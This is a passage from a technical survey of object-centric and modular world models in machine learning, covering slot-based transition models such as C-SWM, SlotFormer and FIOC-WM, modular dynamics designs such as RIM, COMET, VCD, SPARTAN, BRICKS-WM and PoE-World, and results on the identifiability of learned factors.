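Once the state consists of slots, the transition model has to predict how each will change. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) presented an early and simple design called C-SWM. It predates Slot Attention and finds objects more crudely. A convolutional network outputs $K$ maps of the image, each meant to activate on one object, and a second network turns each map into a short vector $z_t^k$.

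Suppose blocks A and B stand in neighbouring cells of a grid and the agent tries to move A into B's cell. In the grid worlds used to test C-SWM, a block cannot enter an occupied cell. The model first computes a message for every ordered pair of objects, then uses the messages to predict each object's change:

$$e_t^{(i,j)} = f_{\text{edge}}(z_t^i, z_t^j)$$
$$\Delta z_t^j = f_{\text{node}}\Big(z_t^j,\; a_t^j,\; \sum_{i \neq j} e_t^{(i,j)}\Big)$$

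Here $a_t^j$ is the part of the action that applies to object $j$, and adding $\Delta z_t^j$ to $z_t^j$ gives the predicted next state. The message from B to A can indicate that the cell is occupied, in which case $f_{\text{node}}$ should return no change for A. A network that received only A's vector and the action would not have this information.

C-SWM trains the encoder and the transition model together, without rebuilding the image. It compares the prediction with the encoding of the real next frame, and also compares that encoding with $\tilde{z}_t$, the encoding of a random state from stored experience:

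$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z_t^k + \Delta z_t^k,\; z_{t+1}^k\big) + \max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\tilde{z}_t^k,\; z_{t+1}^k\big)\Big)$$

The function $d$ is squared distance, and Kipf and colleagues set the margin $\gamma$ to 1. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second adds a penalty when the random state lies too close to the real next state. If the average squared distance between them is 0.4, the penalty is 0.6, and beyond 1 it is zero. This penalty guards against the collapse described earlier, in which every image gets the same vector. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) found three cases in which changing how the random states were sampled had a surprisingly large effect on performance.

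Kipf and colleagues tested C-SWM by having it predict ten steps ahead and checking whether the true outcome was the closest match to the prediction among many candidate states. In a grid world of flat shapes, the true outcome was the closest match 99.9% of the time. This fell to 89.7% without messages between objects and to 24.1% with a single undivided state, though the last result varied a lot between training runs. The grid has about 6.4 million possible states, far more than the training data contained, so the model had to generalise to new arrangements.

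C-SWM has a factored state but no separate mechanism for each object, because every object uses the same $f_{\text{node}}$ and every pair uses the same $f_{\text{edge}}$. This sharing lets experience with one block improve predictions for all of them. But if somebody glues block B to the table, an engineer cannot edit B's rule without also editing A's. Other designs keep several reusable dynamics modules and choose among them. The architecture of C-SWM also does not guarantee a division into objects because, as Kipf and colleagues point out, the network can store the same information in every slot.

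### What SlotFormer changed

C-SWM predicts from a single time step. A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so in its physics tests C-SWM received two frames stacked together. SlotFormer takes the slots from several past frames, six in one set of experiments and fifteen in another, and feeds them all to one Transformer, which can relate any object in any of those frames to any other. Earlier models used separate networks for interactions between objects and for change over time. SlotFormer predicts the next set of slots, adds them to the sequence and repeats.

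Two design choices keep long rollouts coherent. The Transformer receives a label for each slot's time but not for its place in the list, so it treats all slots alike. Wu and colleagues also train it on its own predictions instead of the true slots, so it learns to handle its own errors. When they trained it on true slots, a measure of visual error rose from 0.080 to 0.106.

They also trained the same kind of Transformer on image patches. On videos of colliding objects, this model's visual error was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for SlotFormer. Its frames were sharp, but objects moved wrongly or changed colour. This is fairly direct evidence that slots helped, although the two models also differed in how they encoded and decoded images.

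The benefits for reasoning and planning were mixed. Adding SlotFormer's rollouts to a question-answering system raised its accuracy on questions about future collisions from 87.3% to 93.3%. On Physion, a more realistic test of whether two objects will touch, rollouts raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.1%, while people scored 74.7%. In PHYRE, a set of puzzles about where to place a ball, the score rose only from 80.7 to 82.0. SlotFormer has no separate action input, so in PHYRE the action appeared only as a ball in the first frame. Later object-based models address interventions more directly, including Causal-JEPA, which Kim classes as causal.

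### Representing interactions as well as objects

In C-SWM and SlotFormer, every object can influence every other at every step, and the network has to learn when the influence is zero. Yet the finger and the blocks affect one another only when they touch. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, made this explicit in a model called FIOC-WM. It starts with slots computed from pretrained features and splits each object's state into constant properties $c^i$, such as colour or mass, and changing ones $d_t^i$, such as position. It also infers a graph of which objects are interacting at that moment. Leaving out random noise, the assumed dynamics are

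$$d_{t+1}^i = f_{\text{self}}(d_t^i, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d_t^i, d_t^j, c^j)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with object $i$. Before A reaches B, the sum for B is empty and B's next position depends on nothing else in the scene. On contact, a link appears and A's state enters B's equation.

FIOC-WM also uses the graph for planning. A high-level policy chooses which interaction to bring about next, such as arm with kettle and then kettle with stove, and a low-level policy carries it out. Feng and colleagues tested it in simulation on a robot arm that pushes cubes and flips switches, on kitchen tasks, and on the household benchmarks iGibson and Libero. They compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two world-model agents without object slots, and with EIT, which uses object representations but no world model. The table gives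 success rates under conditions that differed from training.

| Change at test time | Task | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | EIT | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | Push and switch | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Object attributes | iGibson | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Object attributes | Libero | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Attribute combinations | Push and switch | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
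| Attribute combinations | Libero | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Skill combinations | Push and switch | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Skill combinations | Franka Kitchen | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

FIOC-WM did best in six of the seven rows, and its lead was clearest where the robot had to combine skills in new ways. Some of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Libero with changed attributes, for instance, FIOC-WM scored 0.76 ± 0.14 and EIT scored 0.73 ± 0.12.

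It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from modelling interactions. When Feng and colleagues replaced the inferred graph with one linking every object to every other, success on new attribute combinations in Libero fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Removing the two-level policy instead lowered it to 0.42, and such a policy is a large advantage in itself. In predicting images, FIOC-WM was close to DINO-WM, which plans with pretrained features without dividing them into objects. FIOC-WM's visual error was lower on Libero (0.027 against 0.035) and higher in the kitchen (0.038 against 0.035).

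### Where slots break down

The user has to choose the number of slots. In Slot Attention, the user can add slots after training because all slots start from the same distribution. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then used eleven slots on scenes of up to ten, and the masks remained good. Unneeded slots stayed empty apart from some background. C-SWM's network has a fixed number of slots, and the best number was hard to predict. In the Atari game Space Invaders, C-SWM predicted the next state 48.5% of the time with five slots and 31.5% with one. In Pong, one slot did better, at 36.5% against 20.5% for five. *MetaSlot* (2025) is one of several papers that try to avoid a fixed number of slots.

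Spare slots also create a risk that one object will be split between two slots. The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this, since pictures of B's left and right halves combine into a good picture of B. Splitting is worse for a world model than for image reconstruction, because the transition model has to learn that the two halves always move together, and editing one slot to move B moves only half the block. *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots. Objects can also share a slot or lose their outlines. In one of five training runs on images of Tetris-like pieces, Slot Attention divided the scene into stripes. That failure was easy to spot because the reconstruction error was much higher than usual.

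Some things have no correct number of parts. If a robot pours water from a jug into two cups, one body of water becomes two, with a few drops on the table, and no rule determines which of them should keep the original slot. Representing a liquid as many small particles avoids drawing a boundary but greatly increases the number of parts. C-SWM also has trouble with identical objects, because its encoder relies on visible differences to tell objects apart.

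That makes the amount of computation needed for interactions a problem. With $K$ objects, C-SWM computes $K(K-1)$ messages per step, which is 20 for five objects and 2,450 for fifty. Kipf and colleagues suggest linking only near neighbours, so that the number of messages would grow in proportion to $K$. The computation for SlotFormer's attention also grows with the square of the number of slots, but there are far fewer slots than patches. Six frames of seven slots give 1,764 pairs to compare, while six frames of 256 patches give about 2.4 million. When planning over interactions, the number of possibilities can grow faster than quadratically. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be interacting, there are about 35 trillion possible graphs. FIOC-WM therefore considers only one or two objects at a time when choosing its next goal. The error in its inferred graphs also rose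 from 0.09 with three objects to 0.27 with nine.

### Do slots still generalise better than pretrained features?

Networks such as DINOv2 now produce such good features that researchers disagree about whether to add slots. Kapl and colleagues give the best recent evidence in favour. They made synthetic scenes from objects with known shapes, sizes and materials, and kept a fifth of the possible combinations of these properties out of training. For example, a system might see metal cubes and rubber balls in training, then have to answer questions about rubber cubes. A small Transformer answered the questions using either the 256 DINOv2 patches or seven slots made from them.

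With a two-layer Transformer, slots changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +12.3 percentage points across nine training sets. With five layers, most of the advantage disappeared. On one of the three synthetic worlds, patches scored 85.4% and slots 82.5% when training covered most combinations, and both scored about 55% when it covered only a fifth. Slots also needed fewer training images and less computation. Having fewer vectors did not fully explain the advantage, since compressing the patches to seven vectors by other means generally gave worse results. But even a perfect division into objects was not enough for reliable generalisation, since a system given the true properties of every object struggled to reach 80% on the hardest version of that synthetic world.

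The result is nearly the reverse on photographs. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, connected four slot methods and their underlying features to pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The underlying features did better than the slots in all but a few results on one benchmark. With one of the language models, DINOv2 features scored 86.8 on a test of whether a named object is in the picture, and slots built from them scored between 81.6 and 82.5. On a test of locating an object from a description, the features scored 65.5 and the best slot method scored 43.9. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 64 or 144 did not close the gap.

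These findings are compatible. Kapl and colleagues tested new combinations in scenes with a few clearly separate objects, where a compact description loses little. The benchmarks in *Lost in the Slots* do not systematically hold out combinations, so they mostly measure how much useful information the slots keep. Slots seem worth using when data or computation is scarce and objects are distinct, but current slot encoders lose too much detail on natural images. Feng and colleagues found a similar loss in a simple synthetic world, where grouping DINOv2 features into slots tended to make colour and shape harder to recover. Both larger studies used still images, so neither tested whether slots help predict the effect of an action.

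The problem may lie more in how slots store information than in the division into objects. Dey and colleagues kept the regions that one slot method had found but replaced each slot with the plain average of the DINOv2 features in its region. The score on a general image benchmark rose from 1,436 to 1,614, close to the 1,661 of the undivided features. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) drop slots entirely. They cut objects out of the image with a pretrained segmentation model and encode each one separately, which handles any number of objects and clearly outperformed slot methods when backgrounds were misleading. They conclude that the field has largely achieved its goal of obtaining separate representations of objects. A world model must still match each segment to the same object in the next frame and decide what counts as a separate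 part, since a robot that has to lift the lid off a kettle needs to represent the two separately.

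## Dividing the dynamics into reusable mechanisms

A world model can keep each object in its own slot and still predict all of them with one entangled network, as C-SWM does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *BRICKS-WM* that object-centric world models for control usually have this limitation. Because the transition model is trained as a single joint predictor, it is difficult to freeze the part that is still accurate and relearn the rest.

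Several groups have therefore divided the transition model itself. Their designs differ in what each module receives, how the model chooses which modules to use, and what it must relearn when the environment changes. Most rely on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the idea that a change in the environment usually alters only a few mechanisms.

### Modules that compete for the input

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits the hidden state of a recurrent network into modules, each with its own state and weights. At each time step the input arrives as a set of vectors, to which the model adds a vector of zeros. Each module assigns attention weights to these vectors according to how well they match its current state. A large attention weight on the zero vector means the input has little relevance to that module. The model activates the modules with the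 least attention weight on the zero vector, for instance four out of six. Each active module uses the input to update its state, then takes in information from the other modules through another attention step. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.

An ordinary network could in principle learn the same separation, but it would have to set most of its recurrent connections to exactly zero (five sixths of them for six independent processes of equal size).

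Goyal and colleagues tested the design by changing the conditions without retraining any module. In one task, a network receives a short sequence followed by a series of blank inputs, and then has to reproduce the sequence. They trained with 50 blank steps and tested with 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while the error of an LSTM, a standard monolithic recurrent network, rose from 0.00 to at least 3.56. In another test, networks trained on videos of four bouncing balls had to predict the motion of six to eight. The modular network again did better, and doubling the size of the LSTM barely changed the gap.

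These results suggest that leaving irrelevant parts of the state unchanged helps. They are weaker evidence that each module learned one mechanism of the environment. When Goyal and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits at 14 × 14 pixels and tested them at 24 × 24, accuracy was 38.1% with four of the six modules active, 22.1% with five and 30.9% with all six. The LSTMs scored between 21.9% and 25.2%, so the benefit depended heavily on the number of active modules. On Atari games, removing the competition for input hurt performance, but the network still beat the LSTM. A follow-up, *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021), used the same style of competition and repeated the claim that it makes modules specialise.

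### Modules that compete to predict

In COMET, which Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Compete and Compose*, introduced, modules compete on the accuracy of their predictions. Each mechanism $m$ is a small network that takes the vectors of two objects, $i$ and $j$, and outputs the change it predicts in object $i$. During training, every mechanism makes a prediction with every possible partner $j$, and only the best prediction for each object counts towards the loss:

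$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \min_{m,j}\; d\big(z_i^t + \Delta z_i^t(m,j),\; z_i^{t+1}\big)$$

Suppose block A moves from position 4 to position 5, and one mechanism predicts 4.9 while another predicts 4.2. Training adjusts only the mechanism that predicted 4.9, which makes it more likely to give the closest prediction for similar motions later. The other mechanism can still specialize in something else.

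Lei and colleagues trained COMET on videos from several environments with different rules. To adapt it to a new environment, they froze all the mechanisms and trained only a selector, which uses the current state to pick a mechanism and a partner for each object. One new environment contained four coloured particles, with springs between particles of the same colour and repulsion between particles of different colours. COMET's training had included both interactions but not this combination of rules.

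With only a few episodes from the new environment, COMET's rollouts were more accurate than those of C-SWM, which Lei and colleagues fine-tuned as a whole. With enough data, the two models did about equally well. The pattern was the same in simulated traffic. In simulated hockey, C-SWM did better, probably because a player's next move depends on the whole scene, while each COMET mechanism takes only one other object into account. Because its mechanisms are frozen, COMET also cannot learn a kind of interaction that was absent from its training.

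### One module for each variable

An earlier model from the same group follows the causal factorisation more directly. In the model of Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, or VCD, every latent variable has its own transition network. The training data come from an undisturbed environment and several altered versions of it. The learner knows which version produced each trajectory, but not what differs between them. For environment $k$, the transition model is

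$$p^{(k)}(z^t \mid z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i^{(0)}(z_i^t \mid x_i)^{\,1-R_{ki}}\; p_i^{(k)}(z_i^t \mid x_i)^{\,R_{ki}}, \qquad x_i = M_i \odot [z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}]$$

Here $M_i$ is a list of zeros and ones that blanks out everything except the parents of variable $i$. When the switch $R_{ki}$ is 0, the last factor has exponent 0 and so equals 1, which leaves the mechanism $p_i^{(0)}$ that all environments share. When $R_{ki}$ is 1, a mechanism specific to environment $k$ replaces the shared one. This is the same operation as replacing a factor in a causal Bayesian network, applied from one time step to the next.

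VCD learns the parents and the switches together with the networks. Its training objective includes a small penalty for each parent and for each switch that is on, which favors models with few influences between variables and few mechanisms that differ between environments. Lei and colleagues also assume that the graph of influences is the same in every environment, that no variable affects another within a single time step, and that the way the state produces observations never changes.

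VCD was tested on four simulated particles connected by springs and by forces resembling electric ones. It was trained on 2,000 trajectories from each of six environments, then given a new environment in which particle 1 could move only horizontally. When the observations were linear mixtures of the particles' coordinates, VCD needed a single trajectory to find that only the mechanism for particle 1's vertical position had changed. It relearned that module and kept the other 15. When the observations were camera images, it also relearned only a few modules.

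Lei and colleagues compared VCD with RSSM, the monolithic recurrent transition model on which the Dreamer agents build. With few trajectories, RSSM overfitted whether they started from a pretrained transition model or trained a new one. But VCD's causal graph was only partly right. In the experiment with mixed coordinates, it found 19 true links, missed 7 and added 8 false ones. VCD also found all the variables that the training interventions had affected, but wrongly included five that they had not.

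### Adapting to a heavier block

The rules given earlier for the finger and the blocks do not involve mass, because a slow finger simply carries the block along. Suppose instead that the finger flicks block A with strength $u$ and friction brings the block to rest before the next time step. The block's starting speed is proportional to $u/m$, where $m$ is its mass, and the distance it slides is proportional to the square of that speed. In suitable units,

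$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \left(\frac{u_t}{m}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model has learned this rule for a block with $m = 1$. Someone then replaces the block with one twice as heavy, and the robot flicks it three times while block B is too far away to be hit.

| Strength of flick | Slide predicted by the old module | Actual slide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.25 |

The modules for the finger, block B and the lamp still predict correctly, so turning on a switch for any of them would add a penalty without improving the fit. A new module for A also adds one penalty, but it can reduce the total squared error from about 55 with the old module to zero. The best setting of the switches is therefore 0 for the finger, 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for the lamp.

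If the new module keeps the form of the old rule, it only has to learn the factor 0.25 that multiplies $u^2$. One flick is enough to determine this factor, and the other two confirm it. A neural module has many more weights to fit, so after three flicks it might be accurate only for flicks of similar strength. A monolithic network has the same problem. In addition, fine-tuning it on the three flicks changes weights it also uses to predict block B and the lamp, and the flicks provide little data to keep those predictions accurate.

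The change is no longer local once A slides into B. A heavier block hits harder at the same speed, so the rule for B has to change too. Both local and wider changes can occur among VCD's particles. Making particle 2 heavier changes only the rules for its own two coordinates, each of which has its own module in VCD. Making particle 1 or 3 heavier also changes the rules for particle 4, because the force between them depends on their masses. Lei and colleagues tested the simpler case, a heavier particle 2, and VCD again predicted better than the monolithic models when data were scarce.

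A modeller can also avoid changing any rule by making mass part of the state, as FIOC-WM does with constant properties of objects. Swapping the block then changes $m$ from 1 to 2, and B's rule can also use the new value. The number of modules that need relearning therefore depends partly on which quantities the modeller treats as variables rather than fixed parts of a rule.

### Sparse links between objects

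VCD uses the same graph of influences at every time step. This works poorly for objects that move around and collide, because any object may affect any other at some point, so a fixed graph has to link nearly all of them. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) instead infers a new graph at each time step. It is a Transformer whose inputs are the objects' vectors. For each pair of objects, it draws a gate $A_{ij}$, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned and computed from the two objects, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A gate of 0 blocks all information from object $j$ to object $i$.

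A Transformer has several layers, so information can also travel indirectly. If one layer passes information from the finger to block A and the next passes it from A to B, the finger affects the prediction for B although no gate connects them. SPARTAN therefore counts paths through all $L$ layers:

$$\bar{A} = (A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ is included because each object also keeps its own information from layer to layer. Training reduces the expected number of paths as far as possible while keeping predictions at least as good as those of a fully connected model.

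SPARTAN uses one Transformer rather than a separate network for each mechanism. It represents a change in the environment by one extra vector, which enters the Transformer alongside the objects and can pass information to those the change affects. To adapt the model, Lei and colleagues fitted this vector to five trajectories and kept the network's weights fixed. The changes included new combinations of known alterations to the game Pong and different numbers of objects in CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, cannons and ladders. SPARTAN had lower error than an ordinary Transformer fine-tuned on the same trajectories. For changes that had occurred in training, it often did as well as when Lei and colleagues gave it the environment's identity as input.

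That comparison favours SPARTAN because fitting a single vector carries less risk of overfitting than fine-tuning a whole Transformer, so some of the advantage may not come from sparse links. But a vector can express only a limited range of changes. Lei and colleagues give the example of a ball that starts to teleport. Fine-tuning could eventually capture this change, but it may not correspond to any vector.

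Their other results show more clearly what the sparse links contribute. In CREATE, SPARTAN's graphs differed from the true ones by 1.17 links on average, against 6.29 for graphs read off an ordinary Transformer's attention and 8.77 for a model with a fixed graph. The prediction errors were much closer together, at 246.6, 265.5 and 277.4, so ordinary prediction tests were a poor guide to whether a model had the right links. But removing objects that had no influence on the outcome changed the Transformer's error by 138% on average and the fixed-graph model's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed least.

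### Reusing a frozen background

BRICKS-WM uses a much coarser division, with one module for the agent's body and one for everything else. The agent module first computes the body's next state from its previous state and the action. An interface network then computes four numbers from this new state and the action. The background module computes its own next state from its previous state and those four numbers, without access to the agent's state. A penalty on the information in the interface discourages it from carrying details specific to one body.

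Zhang and colleagues trained this model on one simulated movement task and moved it to another. Of the two dynamics modules, they trained the agent module from scratch, while they froze the core of the background module and fine-tuned its output layers. They also froze the image encoder and decoder, and trained the interface and reward predictor from scratch. Training on the new task took 500,000 steps, the same number used to train the monolithic agents on it from scratch.

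A useful control kept the inherited vision system but started the core of the background module afresh. The table shows average final returns.

| Old task → new task | Frozen background | Fresh background | DreamerV3 from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk → Walker Run | 746 | 742 | 636 |
| Walker Walk → Cheetah Run | 722 | 689 | 821 |
| Walker Walk → Hopper Hop | 321 | 167 | 281 |
| Walker Run → Walker Walk | 940 | 951 | 958 |

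Relearning the background dynamics made almost no difference to the final return when the body stayed the same. Hopper Hop may be an exception, but its results varied widely between runs (321 ± 100 against 167 ± 215). The frozen module helped more early in training. After 100,000 steps on Cheetah Run, the return was 465 with the frozen background and 316 with the relearned one. Across the twelve transfers that Zhang and colleagues tried, reuse ended ahead of DreamerV3 in two and ahead of TD-MPC2 in six. This is fairly weak evidence for reusing dynamics, since much of the benefit seems to come from the inherited vision system.

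The design also assumes that the agent affects the background but not the reverse. In reality, the ground pushes back on a foot, and a block glued to the table stops the finger. Zhang and colleagues let the agent module learn these effects from the images, and acknowledge that this may fail where objects push on each other a lot.

### Multiplying the predictions of small programs

Modules do not have to be neural networks. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of short Python programs, each describing one regularity, such as the player dying on touching a skull. The world model multiplies their predictions:

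$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Every program receives the full history of observations and actions. Its output becomes a probability distribution that peaks at the value it predicts. If a program does not set some property of an object, it gives all values of that property equal probability, which multiplies every option by the same number and so has no effect. The method learns the weights $\theta_i$ by fitting the product to the observed data, then deletes programs with very low weights.

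Suppose block B can move 0, 1 or 2 units in a step, and a program for pushed blocks gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Somebody then glues the block down, and a new program with a weight of 2 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model multiplies each old probability by the square of the new one, which gives $0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.064$, $0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.008$ and $0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.001$. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 88%, 11% and 1%, so the model now predicts that the block will stay where it is. The old program stays in the model unchanged, and programs about the lamp do not affect the result.

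Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave an agent demonstrations of under 1,000 frames for each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They then altered Pong to have three balls and three opponents, and gave Montezuma's Revenge a different map with more enemies and ladders. The agent received no demonstrations of the altered games, but it kept the programs from the original games and could revise them during at most 3,000 steps of play.

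WorldCoder, the monolithic comparison, has a language model write the whole world model as one program. In the altered Pong, PoE-World's agent, which uses many programs, lost by about 14 points on average, and WorldCoder lost by 19. In both versions of Montezuma's Revenge, only PoE-World's agent collected the key that earns the first points, although its plans succeeded in just five of nine attempts on the original and four of nine on the altered version. WorldCoder's program for this game allowed the player to fly around the map. It had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000.

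Both systems use code written by language models, so comparing them isolates the effect of modularity better than comparing code with a neural network would. The test is still imperfect because PoE-World also handles probabilities and can rule out physically impossible scenes. It also takes a ready-made list of objects as input, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector by hand for each game.

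### Do modules learn separate mechanisms?

Giving a network several modules does not guarantee that each will learn a different mechanism. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data with a known division into rules. In the simplest task, a network received two random numbers and a label, and had to return a weighted sum of the numbers. Each label stood for one rule, which set the weights. Other tasks suited recurrent and attention networks. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules.

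Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four kinds. The first kind was monolithic. The second was modular and learned to choose modules based on the whole input. The third was also modular but chose based on the label alone, which excluded all irrelevant information. The fourth was an ideal case in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule themselves.

One problem they measured was collapse, in which some modules go almost unused. If all $R$ rules are equally common and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does, their measure for the least used module is

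$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

$C_W$ is 0 when four modules each receive a quarter of the activation, and 1 when one of them never activates. Choosing modules at random would also divide activation equally, so Mittal and colleagues separately measured how closely modules and rules matched one to one.

The ideal networks performed best in most comparisons, especially with many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment collapsed significantly and specialised poorly. Both problems grew with the number of rules and persisted even when the choice depended only on the label. The learned modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones, but often by a small margin, and with few rules a monolithic network sometimes did better. Separate mechanisms were therefore useful, but ordinary training did not reliably produce them. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further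 constraints or different training methods.

Later systems have tried several, and their results largely support the diagnosis. Lei and colleagues compared COMET with Neural Production Systems, a similar design that learns its modules and selector together. COMET's mechanisms mostly matched the true interactions, while those of Neural Production Systems matched none. The test put Neural Production Systems at a disadvantage, though, because the training data mixed environments in which the same state calls for different mechanisms, and its selector uses only the state. Competition alone was also not enough for COMET. In one example without an initial period of training all mechanisms equally, only two ended up in use. Mechanisms also blended several interactions unless a mechanism had to perform best over several consecutive steps to win.

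Lei and colleagues found a similar problem with links between objects. Ordinary attention learned many false links until they added a penalty. BRICKS-WM avoids the assignment problem by fixing the modules' roles in advance. It also penalizes the image area of the agent's slot so that the slot captures the small moving body and not the scenery. These remedies depend on information that an agent in an unfamiliar environment may lack. For example, COMET and SPARTAN both received the true outlines of the objects in their image-based tests.

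The small margin that Mittal and colleagues found does not rule out a larger benefit in adaptation. They gave every network unlimited data and tested it on the rules it had trained on, with only simple changes such as longer sequences or more widely spread inputs. VCD and COMET showed their clearest gains when data were scarce and a rule, or the choice between rules, had changed. COMET's advantage over C-SWM disappeared once both had plenty of data from the new environment, which fits the small margins in Mittal and colleagues' larger study.

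## Whether the parts stay the same over time and across training runs

Even when one training run gives each mechanism its own module, a second run on the same data may divide the environment differently. An edit written for the component that represents block B is useless in a retrained model where that component represents a mixture of B and the lamp. What a part represents can also change in the middle of a video, or as the model keeps learning.

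### Two runs with equal error and different parts

Let $A$ be the position of block A and $L$ the brightness of the lamp, scaled so that they are independent standard Gaussian variables. Suppose that each keeps the same fraction $\rho$ of its value from one step to the next and also receives some fresh noise. One training run stores $A$ and $L$ in separate components. Another stores a rotated version:

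$$z_1 = \frac{A + L}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{L - A}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on $A^2 + L^2$, which equals $z_1^2 + z_2^2$. The rotated components are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, and each keeps the same fraction $\rho$ of its value. A decoder can undo the rotation before drawing the image, so the two models make the same predictions. But raising $z_1$ by 1 in the second model raises both $A$ and $L$ by 0.71.

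Identifiability rules out such alternatives, except for harmless ones such as reordering the components or flipping a sign. Researchers often measure it with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned component with one true factor and averages the strength of the correlations. The rotated model scores only 0.71, although a linear readout recovers $A$ and $L$ from it perfectly. The same score can compare two training runs when nobody knows the true factors. Theorems about capable agents can show that the agents' memories agree up to a recoding, but that recoding may mix the parts as the rotation does.

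The rotation would be detectable if the block and the lamp changed at different rates. With $\rho = 0.9$ for the block and 0.5 for the lamp, the expected next value of $z_1$ is $0.7 z_1 - 0.2 z_2$, which depends on $z_2$. A learner that assumed each component depends only on its own past would therefore reject the rotated version.

Without assumptions of some kind, the same problem arises for non-Gaussian factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors so that every output depends on every factor, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. One such function can be built by stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating, and undoing the stretching. A learner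 that sees only unlabelled images therefore cannot tell the original factors from the mixed ones.

Popular methods may still find the right factors in practice despite the theorem, perhaps because their architectures suit ordinary images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores for separating factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest, so a lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

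They also could not pick out the good runs without labels, because neither reconstruction error nor the other unsupervised scores they tried reliably identified them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of separation do not always agree. All the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few random variables and rebuild it, and they were trained on still images without actions. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on regularisation alone, but a world model can also learn from actions and from how the environment changes over time.

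### What restores identifiability

Interventions are one source of extra information. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), the learner has ordinary data plus recordings in which somebody held one latent variable at a fixed value. If the function from latent variables to observations is an invertible polynomial, and the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, accurate reconstruction already forces each learned component to be a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. For the block and the lamp, this gives

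$$\hat{z}_k = \alpha A + \beta L + c$$

Now suppose someone holds the lamp constant while the block keeps moving, and training forces one component to stay constant across those recordings. Since $A$ varies and $L$ does not, $\alpha$ must be zero, so this component describes the lamp alone. Training requires labels showing which recordings contain the intervention, but not which variable was held constant. Repeating this for every variable identifies them all. Weaker interventions, which change a variable without holding it constant, may leave small groups of variables mixed. For non-polynomial decoders, Ahuja and colleagues obtain only an approximate guarantee, which requires holding each variable at many different values.

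An agent can rarely hold one variable fixed for a whole dataset. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) instead uses sequences in which factors are intervened on at some steps and not others. At each step the learner knows which factors the interventions target, but not their new values. If two factors always receive interventions together, or never receive any, the data may not be enough to separate them. For instance, the data may give no reason to describe a ball's position with horizontal and vertical axes rather than two diagonal ones.

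CITRIS can also recover only part of a factor. In one example, a ball moves freely within one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same position in the other box. The method can attribute the choice of box to the intervention, but not the position within the box. What counts as a part therefore depends partly on what the agent can change.

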